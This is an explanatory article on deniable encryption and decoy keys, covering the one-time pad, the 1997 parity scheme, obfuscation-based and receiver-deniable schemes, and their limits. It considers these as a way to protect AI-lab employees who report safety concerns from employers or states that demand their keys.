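# Decoy keys from deniable encryption as a model for protecting AI-lab insiders who report safety concerns

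## What a decoy key is, and who might coerce an AI-lab insider

Deniable encryption is a family of methods for people who may be forced to hand over the keys to their messages or files. The person under pressure gives up a false key, called a decoy key, which decrypts the material into something harmless.

Suppose a researcher at an AI laboratory writes to an outside body to report that a model failed a safety test. Some weeks later, her employer's security staff tell her to unlock her phone and open her messages. OpenAI reportedly made this demand of three researchers in September 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Refusing looks like an admission and may cost her the job, but complying would reveal the report. A decoy key would let her appear to comply by opening harmless messages, such as an exchange about dinner, while the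 report stayed hidden.

Cryptographers have worked on this problem since 1997, when Canetti, Dwork and colleagues described in *Deniable Encryption* a sender who can invent false random choices that make an encrypted message look like an encryption of something else. In *Bi-Deniable Public-Key Encryption* (2011), O'Neill, Peikert and Waters listed whistleblowers among the people who have sought deniable encryption in practice, along with journalists, and lawyers and activists in repressive regimes. But as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a proposal to give decoy keys to AI-lab insiders, and most of the evidence on how well they would work comes from other settings, such as seized laptops and elections.

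### Keys, ciphertext and metadata

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with special knowledge can unscramble it. The rules for scrambling are the cipher, the special knowledge is the key, and the scrambled result is the ciphertext. *Key Concepts in Encryption*, a guide from the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), uses Julius Caesar's cipher as an example. His key was the number three. Each letter moves three places forward in the alphabet, so COOL becomes FRRO, and the reader moves each letter back three places to unscramble it.

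A Caesar cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Messaging between people who have never met usually relies on a matched pair of keys instead. Anyone may have the recipient's public key and encrypt with it, but only the recipient's private key decrypts the message. The software also mixes in random numbers, so encrypting the same message twice gives two different ciphertexts. A coercer is an employer, state or other party that can demand keys, passwords or explanations and punish refusal. It may demand that the recipient hand over the private key, or that the sender reveal the random numbers used in the encryption. In practice, a coercer with access to an unlocked phone often needs neither.

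Caesar's cipher cannot support a decoy because it has only 25 useful shifts, and a false one turns FRRO into nonsense. A decoy becomes possible if every letter gets its own random shift. With the shifts 4, 11, 7, 20, 2 and 15, the word REPORT becomes VPWITI. Decrypting VPWITI with the shifts 18, 7, 9, 21, 15 and 17 gives DINNER. Both lists look like random numbers, and nothing in the ciphertext shows which is real, so the second list can serve as a decoy key.

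The drawback is that the key must be as long as everything the two people will ever write, and they must share it beforehand. Some of this length is unavoidable. A ciphertext can open to N different messages only if N different keys exist. O'Neill and colleagues conclude from this that the recipient's secret key must be at least as long as the message in any scheme that protects the recipient without extra rounds of communication. One way around the limit is plan-ahead deniability, where the sender picks one or a few false messages when encrypting the real one. Keys can then stay short, but the reporter has to guess in advance what story she will need.

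Metadata is everything about a communication except its content, such as who took part, when, for how long, from where and with which application. EFF's *Why Communication Metadata Matters* compares it to the outside of an envelope. Encrypting a message's text leaves the sender, recipient, time and route readable, and also shows that the two people are using encryption. This can be enough to work out the content. In one of the guide's examples, a phone company knows that a customer spoke to a gynaecologist for half an hour and called an abortion clinic later the same day. If a safety researcher messaged a regulator on the evening after a failed test, the metadata would make the subject about as easy to guess.

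### What was said, that anything was said, and who said it

A person who reports a concern may need to hide what she said, that she said anything, or that she was the one who said it. Protecting one of these can leave the others exposed. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) lists the content of a communication and the fact that it took place as separate things an observer may be after. It defines undetectability as an observer's inability to tell well enough whether a communication exists. It also defines an anonymity set, a group whose members a particular observer cannot tell apart. At an AI lab, that set is everyone who, on the evidence, could be the reporter.

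A decoy key protects what she said but doesn't hide that she sent a message. In the toy example, the coercer already holds VPWITI and may well know who sent it to whom, and the false shifts change only its apparent meaning. O'Neill and colleagues note this limit for messages in general, since exchanging them shows that two people are communicating in some form. How much this matters depends on whom she contacted. A harmless text is believable if it went to an old colleague who now works at a safety organisation, but not if it went to a regulator's tip line. If the employer forbids the contact itself, the content hardly matters.

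The reporter's identity can also leak without anyone accessing her phone. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, describe an employee who reports in confidence to an independent auditor, which soon afterwards investigates her company. The company never sees the report, but it does see the audit. If only a handful of staff had access to the relevant information, the company can narrow its suspects to that handful without obtaining any key.

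### Who can be coerced, and by whom

Canetti and colleagues distinguished attacks on the sender, on the receiver and on both, and a safety report is open to all three. The sender is typically an employee, but may also be an evaluator from another organisation whom the lab allows to test its models and whose access it can withdraw. The recipient might be a journalist, a lawyer or an official; *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) mentions a company's own board and a designated government body. If the recipient gives up the real key, the employee's decoy fails and she is worse off than if she had stayed silent, because the coercer now has two incompatible decryptions of one ciphertext and knows that she lied.

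People other than lab researchers could also end up in this position. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count hundreds of employees on a typical large AI project. They add the staff who build data centres or supply their chips, some of whom would notice an undeclared site.

The employer is the nearest coercer, because it controls the insider's job and often a great deal of their money. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) recounts that in 2024 OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign very broad non-disparagement and non-disclosure terms or lose equity they had already earned. The company apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch,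 2026). Most OpenAI staff also work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's internal whistleblower channels ran through its legal team, which would also defend the company against a complaint.

Fear of this kind of pressure looks reasonable. Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), and fear of retaliation discouraged people in over 40% of the cases. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because thirty cases is a small sample and documented cases probably overrepresent the worst ones.

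An employer also owns the work laptop, the office network and the logs of both. These are part of the reporting channel, which is everything a report passes through: the reporter's device, the network, the service and the recipient. A coercer who can inspect the channel does not have to rely on what the coerced person says.

States can coerce AI insiders through courts, police and border controls, and some can watch a person continuously. The most obvious case is a government that is hiding an AI project or breaking an agreement about one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls for reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have its parties offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe-conduct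 papers.

Baker and colleagues doubt that the usual tools are enough against such an opponent. TLS (the encryption behind secure web pages), VPNs and the anonymity network Tor do not protect people who may be on camera as they type or whose computers may contain a backdoor. Decoy keys have the same weakness, because they work only if the coercer does not already know what the ciphertext contains, and so fail against a coercer who watched the report appear on the screen.

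A decoy key is useful only if the people demanding the real key cannot tell that they received a decoy. A password that wipes a phone does not meet this condition, because they can see what the owner has done. Techlore, a privacy newsletter, describes an activist who gave US agents such a password when they asked him to unlock his phone on his return to the country. Prosecutors charged him under a statute on destroying property to prevent its seizure, and he pleaded not guilty.

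### What others have proposed for AI labs

Most published proposals for protecting AI whistleblowers aim to hide the reporter or the act of reporting. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* recommends anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure channels, some anonymous, for reporting secret AI projects. The Applied Social Media Lab's *Selfhood in the Shadows*, on work at Harvard with the whistleblower organisation Psst, describes tools that hold disclosures in encrypted escrow until they reach a safe threshold.

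Baker and colleagues propose an answer that needs no cryptography. The body that verifies an agreement would keep a physically secure building near the lab, and the agreement would oblige the lab to send many relevant employees there for short visits at regular intervals. Because all of them would go, the visits would hide whether someone reported a concern as well as what they said, and making the visits equally long would keep anyone who spoke up from standing out. This works only if a lab or state has agreed to send its people.

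The closest thing to formal deniability for AI insiders is the audit design of Richter and Kusner. It uses chance where deniable encryption uses false keys. If the auditor sometimes picks its targets at random, a company under audit cannot be sure that anyone reported it. To make this exact, they compare two worlds that differ in a single report, and require that no test on the sequence of audits detect the report at a rate more than δ above the test's own false-alarm rate:

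$$\text{true-positive rate} \le \text{false-positive rate} + \delta.$$

Seeing the audits can therefore add at most δ/2 to the company's chance of guessing correctly whether the report exists. With δ = 0.1, a company that started at even odds would be right at most 55% of the time. The guarantee weakens with each further report from the same person, and three reports raise the limit to 65%.

Under the privacy requirement, an auditor gains little from the reports by picking a company at random with some fixed probability and otherwise choosing the one with the most reports. Richter and Kusner prove that any such rule beats purely random auditing by at most δ. For ten companies and δ = 0.1, it misses the most-reported company at least 80% of the time, compared with 90% for random auditing. They get much better results by adding noise to a running count of reports. Over T audits, the noise grows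 only as the square root of log T, so the auditor will usually choose a company that is clearly ahead in reports.

That design assumes that an honest auditor keeps the reports confidential and that the company has only the audits to go on. It does not protect an employee whose employer already has her phone. Decoy keys are meant for that situation, which may be why the two lines of work have not been connected. AI proposals may also pay so little attention to hiding content because a safety report is supposed to make somebody act. Once somebody does, the employer can often guess what the report said, but still doesn't know who made it.

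### What decides whether a decoy helps

Engineers have built decoys for seized disks and for voters under threat, and cover for newspaper sources. Whether any of these would work at an AI lab depends first on whom the coercer can pressure. A design that protects only the sender fails if the coercer can also pressure the recipient.

Whether a decoy key protects an insider also depends on what the coercer can already see and whether it can check the insider's answer. If an employer has a list of the day's connections, the insider's story has to fit that list. The employer may also be able to check the story against logs, the service's records, or the other person's copy of the messages. Mathematical models of deniable encryption generally assume that the coercer has the ciphertext and whatever secrets the coerced people surrender, but lab security staff may have much more.

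A coercer may also simply not believe the answer. Because everyone knows that the keys may be false, O'Neill and colleagues aim to make coercion pointless rather than to convince the coercer. People who "stick to their stories" never give the real message away. O'Neill and colleagues think this can work where a legal process limits what the coercer may do, since a court with a suspicion and no evidence ought not to punish. They expect that even the strongest form of deniability may fail against someone free to punish until he hears what he wants. An employer of at-will staff falls between the two, because it cannot jail anyone but can dismiss on suspicion.

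They also warn that deniable encryption is unsuitable for anyone who may later want to prove what the real message was. An AI-lab insider might want such proof, for instance if she sues over her dismissal and has to show that she had reported a danger.

Repeated questioning is even harder to defend against. *Plausible Deniability in Fully Homomorphic Computation* (2026), on hiding which computation someone ran on encrypted data, models a coercer who makes repeated demands. The user prepares L computations, one of them real, and reveals a new decoy at each demand. The model allows at most L − 1 demands because the decoys then run out. A court may set such a limit, but an employer who still suspects a leak can question the same researcher again the following week.

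## The 1997 deniable encryption scheme

Canetti and colleagues first circulated their paper on deniable encryption in May 1996 and published it the following year. The coercer in their model is weaker than an employer who keeps coming back with questions. It records a ciphertext on its way to the recipient and, after the message has been sent, demands that the sender reveal the message, the random numbers used to encrypt it and any private keys. She may lie, but the coercer can run the encryption again with her answers and check whether it produces the recorded ciphertext. To pass this check, she needs random numbers that produce the same ciphertext from her false message.

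### The one-time pad

The letter shifts that turn VPWITI into either REPORT or DINNER are a form of the one-time pad, a cipher whose random key is as long as the message and is used only once. On a computer, the letters become bits and the shift becomes XOR, an operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Applying XOR with the same key a second time restores the message.

Suppose a researcher and her outside contact share a random 20-bit key k, and she uses it to send one word about a safety test, FAIL. She numbers the letters from A = 1 and writes each number in five bits to get the message m, then computes the ciphertext c = m XOR k. If a coercer later demands the key, she computes k′ = c XOR m′, where m′ is the word PASS encoded the same way. Decrypting c with k′ gives PASS.

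| | 1st letter | 2nd letter | 3rd letter | 4th letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real message m | F 00110 | A 00001 | I 01001 | L 01100 |
| Real key k | 11010 | 01101 | 11000 | 00111 |
| Ciphertext c = m XOR k | 11100 | 01100 | 10001 | 01011 |
| Decoy message m′ | P 10000 | A 00001 | S 10011 | S 10011 |
| Decoy key k′ = c XOR m′ | 01100 | 01101 | 00010 | 11000 |

The coercer cannot tell k from k′ because all 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits were equally likely to be the key. For every four-letter word, exactly one of those strings turns c into that word. An honest sender of PASS would have drawn k′ just as often as a sender of FAIL would have drawn k. No amount of computing power would help the coercer, and seeing the key gives it no reason to change its beliefs about the message.

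Canetti and colleagues call the one-time pad generally impractical because its key must be as long as the message. A 10-megabyte file of test logs would need 10 megabytes of random bits, which the researcher must have passed to her contact beforehand without the coercer getting a copy. She also can't get by with a shorter key by using it twice. If she had also sent HELP under k, the decoy key k′ would have to produce a plausible message from both ciphertexts, but it turns the second into a number that stands for no letter, followed by EVO.

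People who have never met also need to agree on a key in a way they can later lie about. In *Fully Deniable Interactive Encryption*, Canetti, Park and Poburinnaya regard this as the central problem. With Diffie–Hellman key exchange, the usual method for agreeing on a key over an open line, only one key fits any recorded exchange, so the pair cannot claim to have had another.

### The formal definition

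The 1997 paper concentrates on public-key encryption, which an insider needs when contacting a regulator or a journalist for the first time, because the two share no key. For the message to be deniable, the ciphertext must look as if it could have come from either of two messages, but the recipient must still be able to tell which one the sender meant. The recipient can do this because they hold secret information, called the trapdoor, that lets them see a difference nobody else can.

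Write E(m, r) for the ciphertext that results from encrypting a message m with random choices r. The sender really encrypted m₁ and got c = E(m₁, r). A deniable scheme comes with a faking algorithm φ, which everyone may know, including the coercer. It takes the real message, the real random choices, the ciphertext and the decoy message m₂, and produces false random choices:

$$\tilde r = \varphi(m_1, r, c, m_2).$$

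The sender then hands over m₂ and r̃. For the lie to work, what the coercer now holds must look like what an honest sender of m₂ would have given it. Canetti and colleagues call a scheme δ-deniable if, for every efficient test D that the coercer might run,

$$\left|\Pr[D(m_2, \tilde r, E(m_1, r)) = 1] - \Pr[D(m_2, r', E(m_2, r')) = 1]\right| < \delta,$$

where r′ stands for an honest sender's random choices. The recipient must also still decrypt m₁ correctly, apart from a negligible chance of error, and an ordinary eavesdropper must learn nothing. A coercer who starts at even odds on whether the sender is lying will be right at most 50% + δ/2 of the time, as in Richter and Kusner's audits. For the one-time pad, the two probabilities are equal.

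Coladangelo, Goldwasser and Vazirani (2021), in *Deniable Encryption in a Quantum World*, prove that this definition is equivalent to one in which a sender cannot convincingly prove what she encrypted, even if she wants to. So if a coerced researcher tells the truth, the coercer cannot verify it. O'Neill and colleagues point out that a sender can still keep a proof in reserve by using recognisable numbers, such as the digits of π, as her random choices.

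### Translucent sets

The scheme depends on what Canetti and colleagues call a translucent set, a small subset S of all t-bit strings whose members follow a hidden pattern. Anyone can generate a random member of S, but only the holder of the trapdoor can recognise one. To everyone else, it looks like a random t-bit string. At most one string in 2ᵏ belongs to S, so a string chosen at random will almost never be in it.

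One way to build such a set uses a trapdoor permutation, a scrambling function f that anyone can run forwards but only the trapdoor's holder can run backwards, as in the RSA cipher. It also uses a hard-core bit, a yes-or-no property of a number x that nobody who sees only f(x) can guess noticeably better than chance. To make a member of S, the sender picks a random s-bit number and applies f to it k times. The element is the final number followed by the hard-core bits of the k numbers before it, including the starting number, so its length is t = s + k. The recipient uses the trapdoor to recover those k numbers from the final one, recomputes their hard-core bits and checks that they match.

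A coercer may ask the sender how she produced a particular string. If she tossed coins, her random choices are the string itself. If she made a member of S, her random choice is the starting number. She can always claim that a member of S came from coin tosses by handing over the string and withholding the starting number, and nobody can refute her without the trapdoor. She can almost never pass off coin tosses as a member of S, because she would need a starting number that leads to the right end and the right k bits. Only one starting number leads to that end, and the chance that it also gives the right bits is 1 in 2ᵏ.

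With this alone, a sender could encrypt a 1 as a member of S and a 0 as coin tosses, but she could lie only by claiming that a 1 was a 0. Turning FAIL into PASS means changing five bits from 1 to 0 and six from 0 to 1, and she could not make the last six changes.

### How one lie flips a bit in either direction

The main construction, the parity scheme, avoids this problem by encoding each bit as a row of n elements. Members of S are called S-elements, and strings generated by coin tosses are called R-elements. To send 0, the sender picks a random even number i between 0 and n; to send 1, she picks a random odd one. The row has i S-elements followed by n − i R-elements. The recipient counts the S-elements and reads an even count as 0 and an odd count as 1.

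To lie convincingly, the sender claims that the last S-element was only coin tosses. This lowers the count of S-elements by one, changing it from odd to even or from even to odd. For example, with n = 7, if she sent a 1 with i = 3, the row is S S S R R R R. She presents it as S S R R R R R, which reads as 0. If she sent a 0 with i = 4, she claims that i was 3, and the row reads as 1.

Lies from 1 to 0 are undetectable as long as S-elements look random. With n = 7, the real count is 1, 3, 5 or 7, so the claimed count is 0, 2, 4 or 6, and each comes up exactly as often as it would for an honest sender of 0. Lies from 0 to 1 are flawed at both ends of the range. The real count is 0, 2, 4 or 6, and when it is 0, the sender cannot lie because there is no S-element to pass off as random. Also, honest senders of 1 show a count of 7 a quarter of the time, while liars never do. Banning the count of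 0 would move the problem to lies from 1 to 0, because a sender of 1 whose real count was 1 would then have no believable lie.

For any odd n, each of these two mismatches has probability 2/(n + 1). Canetti and colleagues add the two probabilities and prove that a coercer detects cheating with probability at most 4/n. The chance that the sender cannot change a bit from 0 to 1 when she needs to is about 2/n.

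### How the ciphertext grows

Halving the chance of detection requires doubling the number of elements in the row. The table below assumes a trapdoor permutation on 2,048-bit numbers and k = 64, so each element is 2,112 bits (264 bytes) long. At every row length listed, the recipient would misread fewer than one bit in a trillion.

| Bound on detection, per bit | Elements per bit (n) | Ciphertext for one bit | Ciphertext for FAIL (20 bits) |
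|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 40 | 11 kilobytes | 211 kilobytes |
| 1% | about 400 | 106 kilobytes | 2.1 megabytes |
| 0.1% | about 4,000 | 1.1 megabytes | 21 megabytes |
| One in a million | about 4 million | 1.1 gigabytes | 21 gigabytes |

These bounds apply to a single bit, so the risk of failure grows with the length of the message. In a row of 399 elements, each change from 0 to 1 fails 0.5% of the time, so the six changes that turn FAIL into PASS all succeed about 97% of the time. A report of 1,000 letters has 5,000 bits. An unrelated decoy would need roughly 1,250 of them to change from 0 to 1, and the chance that all of these changes succeed is about 0.2%. Raising that chance to 99% requires rows of about 250,000 elements and a ciphertext of 330 gigabytes for a text that would otherwise take up 625 bytes.

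Canetti and colleagues also looked for a better way to fill the row. If the sender places S-elements at random positions, she almost never ends up with none, but the claimed counts differ from the honest ones by an amount that shrinks only as 1/√n. They report a hybrid that almost never leaves the sender unable to lie and keeps the chance of detection proportional to 1/n, so the row's length still grows at the same rate.

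"Deniable Encryption" also proves that any scheme of this type needs longer ciphertexts to make lies harder to detect. Every lie disowns S-elements, so liars claim fewer of them on average than honest senders do, and a coercer can exploit this by counting. For at least one of the two bit values, the average count drops by half an element or more, which in a row of m elements gives the coercer an advantage of at least 1/(2m). With 400 elements that is about 0.13%, against an upper bound of 1% for the parity scheme, so a better arrangement of the row could reduce the coercer's advantage by a factor of eight at most. Cryptographers usually want this advantage to be negligible, meaning that it falls faster than one over any polynomial in the key length, and the parity scheme achieves that only with ciphertexts too long to send. Sahai and Waters removed the trade-off in 2014 by using program obfuscation,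 a different technique that requires very heavy computation.

The same paper contains a much more compact design that uses only two elements per bit. Ordinary senders encrypt 0 as two R-elements and 1 as one of each kind. A sender who wants to be able to lie encrypts 0 as two S-elements, which the recipient still reads as 0 because the number of S-elements is even. She can later claim that one of them is an R-element to show a 1, or that both are to show an ordinary 0. With this design, the 1,000-letter report takes under 3 megabytes and the chance of detection is negligible.

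The sender followed a special procedure but has to claim that she followed the ordinary one. A coercer might ask why anyone would use the ordinary procedure when the special one can do more. O'Neill and colleagues reply that the claim becomes more believable if the software uses the ordinary procedure by default. That helps only if many people run the software without ever intending to lie. The sender must also know in advance which messages she may later want to deny.

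### Choosing the decoy early or late

With the one-time pad and the parity scheme, the sender can wait until a coercer confronts her to choose a decoy message. Gasti, Ateniese and Blanton call this ad hoc deniability in *Deniable Cloud Storage*. Under plan-ahead deniability, she must choose the decoy when she encrypts.

The ciphertext can be much shorter if the sender chooses the decoys in advance. Canetti and colleagues call this case trivial when the two people already share keys. The sender encrypts each of several messages under its own short key and joins the results into one ciphertext. If coerced, she hands over the key to whichever message she prefers and says it was the only key she used. The ciphertext for a report and one decoy is about twice as long as for the report alone, and each key can be 16 bytes long. Canetti and colleagues had private records in mind, such as a diary or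 the notes of a lawyer or psychiatrist. This version depends on the coercer accepting that the part it cannot read is meaningless, a problem that recurs with hidden volumes on disks.

Canetti and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches, using the public-key scheme only to send a short key and a shared-key deniable scheme for the message itself. With rows of about 400 elements, sending a 128-bit key takes 13.5 megabytes, however long the report is.

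Gasti and colleagues preferred plan-ahead deniability for their own file system because the ad hoc public-key schemes of the time needed a separate ciphertext for nearly every bit. O'Neill and colleagues think that one innocuous message sent along with the real one would often be enough. For an AI-lab insider, the weakness of plan-ahead deniability is that a decoy can become implausible over time. A decoy about dinner that she wrote in March may look absurd in September if her employer has since learned that a journalist received details of a failed test that same evening. Ad hoc deniability would let her fit the story to whatever her employer has already found out, but it would require the enormous ciphertexts in the table.

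### Coercers who do more than ask afterwards

Canetti and colleagues consider the objection that, if the coercer cannot look inside the sender's computer, the sender could just say she deleted the random numbers. They concede that deniable encryption is unnecessary if the coercer accepts this. But they argue that data which check out are nearly always more credible than a claim to have erased or forgotten them, and that some people must keep full records and face punishment for destroying any. O'Neill and colleagues find the excuse believable from a sender, who has no reason to keep the numbers, but much less so from a recipient, who needs a stored key to read anything.

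The 1997 guarantee does not hold against a coercer who approaches the sender before she sends the message. Canetti and colleagues say that nothing can be hidden if the coercer tells the sender in advance what to send. Coladangelo and colleagues describe how the coercer could enforce this order by also dictating the random numbers used in encryption, then checking that the intercepted ciphertext matches the dictated message and numbers. No scheme that runs on conventional computers can prevent this. An employer is unlikely to dictate a researcher's messages to a regulator, but it may well have supplied her laptop. If software on that laptop generates or records the random numbers, the employer can later compare them with the ones she hands over.

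Even a coercer who only measures the device during encryption can gain evidence that the sender's account is false. *Deniable Cryptosystems*, by An, Tian and colleagues, considers a coercer who records how long the original encryption takes and then makes the sender repeat it with the random numbers she claims to have used. An S-element and an R-element take different amounts of work, so a false account runs for a different time. The team implemented the 1997 scheme and one of their own, counted processor cycles, and found that the gap between honest and false accounts was stable and mostly above 54.6 microseconds. Adding redundant steps, so that both runs execute the same instructions, fixed this leak by bringing the gap below 10 nanoseconds. But an employer who can time a laptop's encryption to the microsecond can probably also record its screen, and the redundant steps don't protect against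 that.

Copying the device's memory is a more ordinary danger. Canetti and colleagues assume that the coercer has no direct access to it. This matters because the faking algorithm needs the real message and the real random choices as inputs, so a sender who may later need to fake has to store them. Gasti and colleagues note that the original model covers only intercepted traffic, and that a coercer who obtains this stored information can use it to uncover the real message. In the parity scheme, a single leftover number could expose the false account. If the employer's copy of the disk contains the starting number of an element that the researcher described as coin tosses, anyone can run f forwards from that number and get that exact element. Deleting the number may not protect her, because, as Canetti and colleagues note, the way computers are built makes erasure difficult and unreliable.

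The scheme also does not help against a coercer who punishes the use of such encryption, whatever the message says. *Plausible Deniability in Fully Homomorphic Computation* treats hiding which item is the real one as a weaker property than hiding that anything remains hidden, and the 1997 definition concerns the weaker one. Persiano, Phan and Yung (2022), in *Anamorphic Encryption*, conclude that deniable encryption does not solve the problem of a dictator, who can demand keys before anyone sends anything and outlaw every system he cannot read. *Anamorphic Encryption with CCA Security* (2026) likewise assumes that a cipher built specially for secret communication would quickly arouse suspicion and be blocked. An AI lab can get much the same effect by banning unapproved encryption software on work devices.

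Klonowski, Kubiak and Kutylowski object in *Practical Deniable Encryption* that the 1997 scheme has no purpose besides deniable encryption, so using it suggests a hidden message. The length of the ciphertext adds to the suspicion, because even an employer that sees only the volume of traffic would notice a four-letter word that takes up 2 megabytes.

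## Proofs of which parties can be protected: sender, recipient or both

The 1997 scheme protects only the sender, but an employer or state that suspects a leak to a journalist may question the journalist as well. Later theorems show that the sender, the recipient or both can give a false account that stands up to checking. However, these schemes need extra messages, special software that the parties must deny having used, or obfuscated programs that nobody can yet build at a useful size.

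### Protecting the sender

In the parity scheme, each lie lowers the count of S-elements by one, and a coercer can look for that shift. *Deniable Encryption with Negligible Detection Probability* (Dürmuth and Freeman, 2011) announced a way to lie that leaves every count unchanged. The recipient sends 4n + 1 public keys. The sender encrypts her real bit under n + 1 of them and the opposite bit under n. For the other 2n keys, she draws random ciphertexts without knowing what they contain. The recipient decrypts everything and takes the majority bit.

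To help the sender prepare a lie, the recipient then lists pairs of ciphertexts that contain opposite bits. She picks a pair with one encryption of her real bit and one random ciphertext, and he sends her the private keys for both. If a coercer questions her later, she swaps their roles, claiming that she encrypted the random one on purpose and drew the other at random. Her account then has n + 1 encryptions of the false bit and n of the real one, the same counts as if she had honestly sent the false bit.

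The paper included a detailed proof and was accepted at Eurocrypt, a leading cryptography conference. Within months, Peikert and Waters found a flaw in the proof and what O'Neill and colleagues describe as a "complete break" of the scheme's deniability. Such errors are especially dangerous for a reporter because a coercer can store her ciphertexts for years until someone finds one.

Sahai and Waters succeeded in 2014 with program obfuscation, which rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) explain in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* that no method can turn every program into a perfect black box. Cryptographers therefore aim for indistinguishability obfuscation, which means that if two programs always give the same outputs, nobody can tell which of them an obfuscated copy came from.

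In the Sahai–Waters scheme, the recipient publishes two obfuscated programs. The encryption program takes a bit and a random string and outputs a ciphertext. Before encrypting, it checks whether the string is a coded instruction, such as "for the bit 0, output this ciphertext". A randomly drawn string almost never is one. The faking program takes any ciphertext and either bit and encodes such an instruction as a random-looking string, which makes the encryption program output that ciphertext for that bit.

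A researcher who sent FAIL and wants to claim PASS needs eleven such strings, one for each bit that differs. When the coercer runs the encryption program on her false bits and strings, it produces the recorded ciphertexts. The coercer would have to recognise the coded instructions to catch her, which the obfuscation prevents except with negligible probability.

The faking program also doesn't need the random string that the sender used, so she can delete it, unlike a sender in the 1997 scheme. A copy left on her work laptop would prove little, since anyone could have produced a string matching that ciphertext to either bit, but a draft of the report on the same disk would be much harder to explain.

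### What obfuscation costs

In *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation* (2014), Apon, Huang and colleagues obfuscated a program that only checks whether its input equals one secret 16-bit value. On a 32-core machine, the obfuscation took about seven hours and produced a 31-gigabyte program, which took another three hours to run.

Designs have improved since then, but Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) still call indistinguishability obfuscation "far from practical" in *Diamond iO*. Recent schemes spend much of their time repeating an encryption procedure for every bit of the program's input, and Diamond iO replaces this step with simpler matrix products. In the 2026 roadmap in *Machina iO*, PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, lists obfuscation with inputs of 64 bits or more as a goal and puts the whole roadmap at 10% complete. The Sahai–Waters encryption program needs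 much longer inputs, because each random string must be long enough to hold a coded ciphertext.

Muraleedharan and colleagues ran into the same obstacle with a different application, a signature scheme. With the best current obfuscation method, the size of the obfuscated program grows only slightly faster than linearly with the size of the original. The result was still too large, so they implemented the scheme without the obfuscation that its security requires. For the same reason, an AI-lab insider could not use the Sahai–Waters scheme today.

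Tools that need less computation than obfuscation may not protect senders as well. One such tool is simulatable encryption, which lets people generate realistic ciphertexts without encrypting anything. According to *Deny Whatever You Want* (An and Zhang, 2025), Dachman-Soled proved that no scheme using it as a ready-made component can make a sender's lies as hard to detect as obfuscation does.

### Why a recipient's key runs out of lies

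In the simplest arrangement, which suits a tip line, the recipient publishes a public key and each source sends him a single ciphertext. *Lower and Upper Bounds for Deniable Public-Key Encryption* (Bendlin, Nielsen and colleagues, 2011) proves that his lies are then always detectable to some degree. If his private keys, including the false ones, are at most σ bits long, the coercer's advantage ε satisfies

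$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{2(\sigma+1)},$$

apart from a negligible term.

The proof treats the false key as a storage device. Suppose the recipient holds σ + 1 ciphertexts that all contain 0, and wants them to appear to contain a random string of σ + 1 bits. He alters his key so that the first ciphertext appears to contain the first bit, then alters the resulting key for the second, and so on. Each alteration adds at most ε to the chance that something looks wrong, so the final key must decrypt the ciphertexts to the whole string except with probability of about (σ + 1)ε. But a key of σ bits cannot store σ + 1 random bits and reproduce them all correctly more than half the time, so (σ + 1)ε must be at least one half.

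A coercer can turn this argument into an attack, which Canetti, Park and Poburinnaya call the accumulating attack. The coercer encrypts new messages and repeatedly runs the faking algorithm on the key that the recipient surrendered. Each added lie takes up room in the key until it loses the recipient's original lie, and his source's ciphertext then decrypts to the real report. If he surrendered his real key, it has no earlier lie to lose.

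For a single bit, the bound alone gives little cause for concern. With a 256-bit key, the coercer's advantage could be as low as 0.2%, so a coercer starting at even odds would be right 50.1% of the time. Known schemes are far from reaching this bound. The scheme by Bendlin and colleagues uses many component keys to encrypt one bit, and the table shows how many.

| Coercer's advantage | Shortest key the bound permits | Component keys to protect the recipient | Component keys to protect both people |
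|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 bits | about 10,000 | about 100 million |
| 0.1% | 499 bits | about 1 million | about 1 trillion |
| One in a million | 62 kilobytes | about 1 trillion | about 10²⁴ |

A tip line that uses one key for all its sources faces a further problem, because the key must be at least as long as all the reports the tip line might need to lie about, combined. To lie about 100 reports of 5,000 bits each, it would need a key of at least 62 kilobytes, even with a perfectly efficient scheme.

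The bound does not apply to the recipient if the two people exchange more messages, because he can then act as a sender. The researcher sends him a public key for a sender-deniable scheme. He uses it to encrypt a random 20-bit key k and sends her the result, and she replies with FAIL XOR k. If a coercer questions him, he claims to have sent a different key, chosen so that her reply decrypts to PASS. His lie is as hard to detect as a sender's lie in the underlying scheme.

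A scheme needs at least three messages to make the chance of detecting a lie negligible. The reporter therefore has to write, wait for an answer and write again, which leaves more for an employer to find in its network logs than a single tip would. She also holds the private key that reveals k, so the scheme fails if the coercer gets her key too.

### Separate honest and deniable algorithms

O'Neill and colleagues protect both the sender and the recipient of a single ciphertext by extending the 1997 paper's idea of an ordinary and a special procedure. The recipient also has a normal and a deniable way of generating keys, and under coercion both people claim to have used the normal algorithms. They must agree on the false message, but neither needs the other's secrets to lie.

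One of the two designs by O'Neill and colleagues exploits a rare decryption failure in lattice-based encryption. Each ciphertext contains a small random error, which decryption normally removes. Very occasionally, the error lines up with the recipient's private key so closely that the bit comes out wrong. Many private keys fit the same public key, and a recipient who ran the deniable key generator also has a faking key. He can use it to find a private key that lines up with the error in a particular ciphertext, so that the ciphertext decrypts to the opposite bit. O'Neill and colleagues prove that this private key looks like one from the normal generator.

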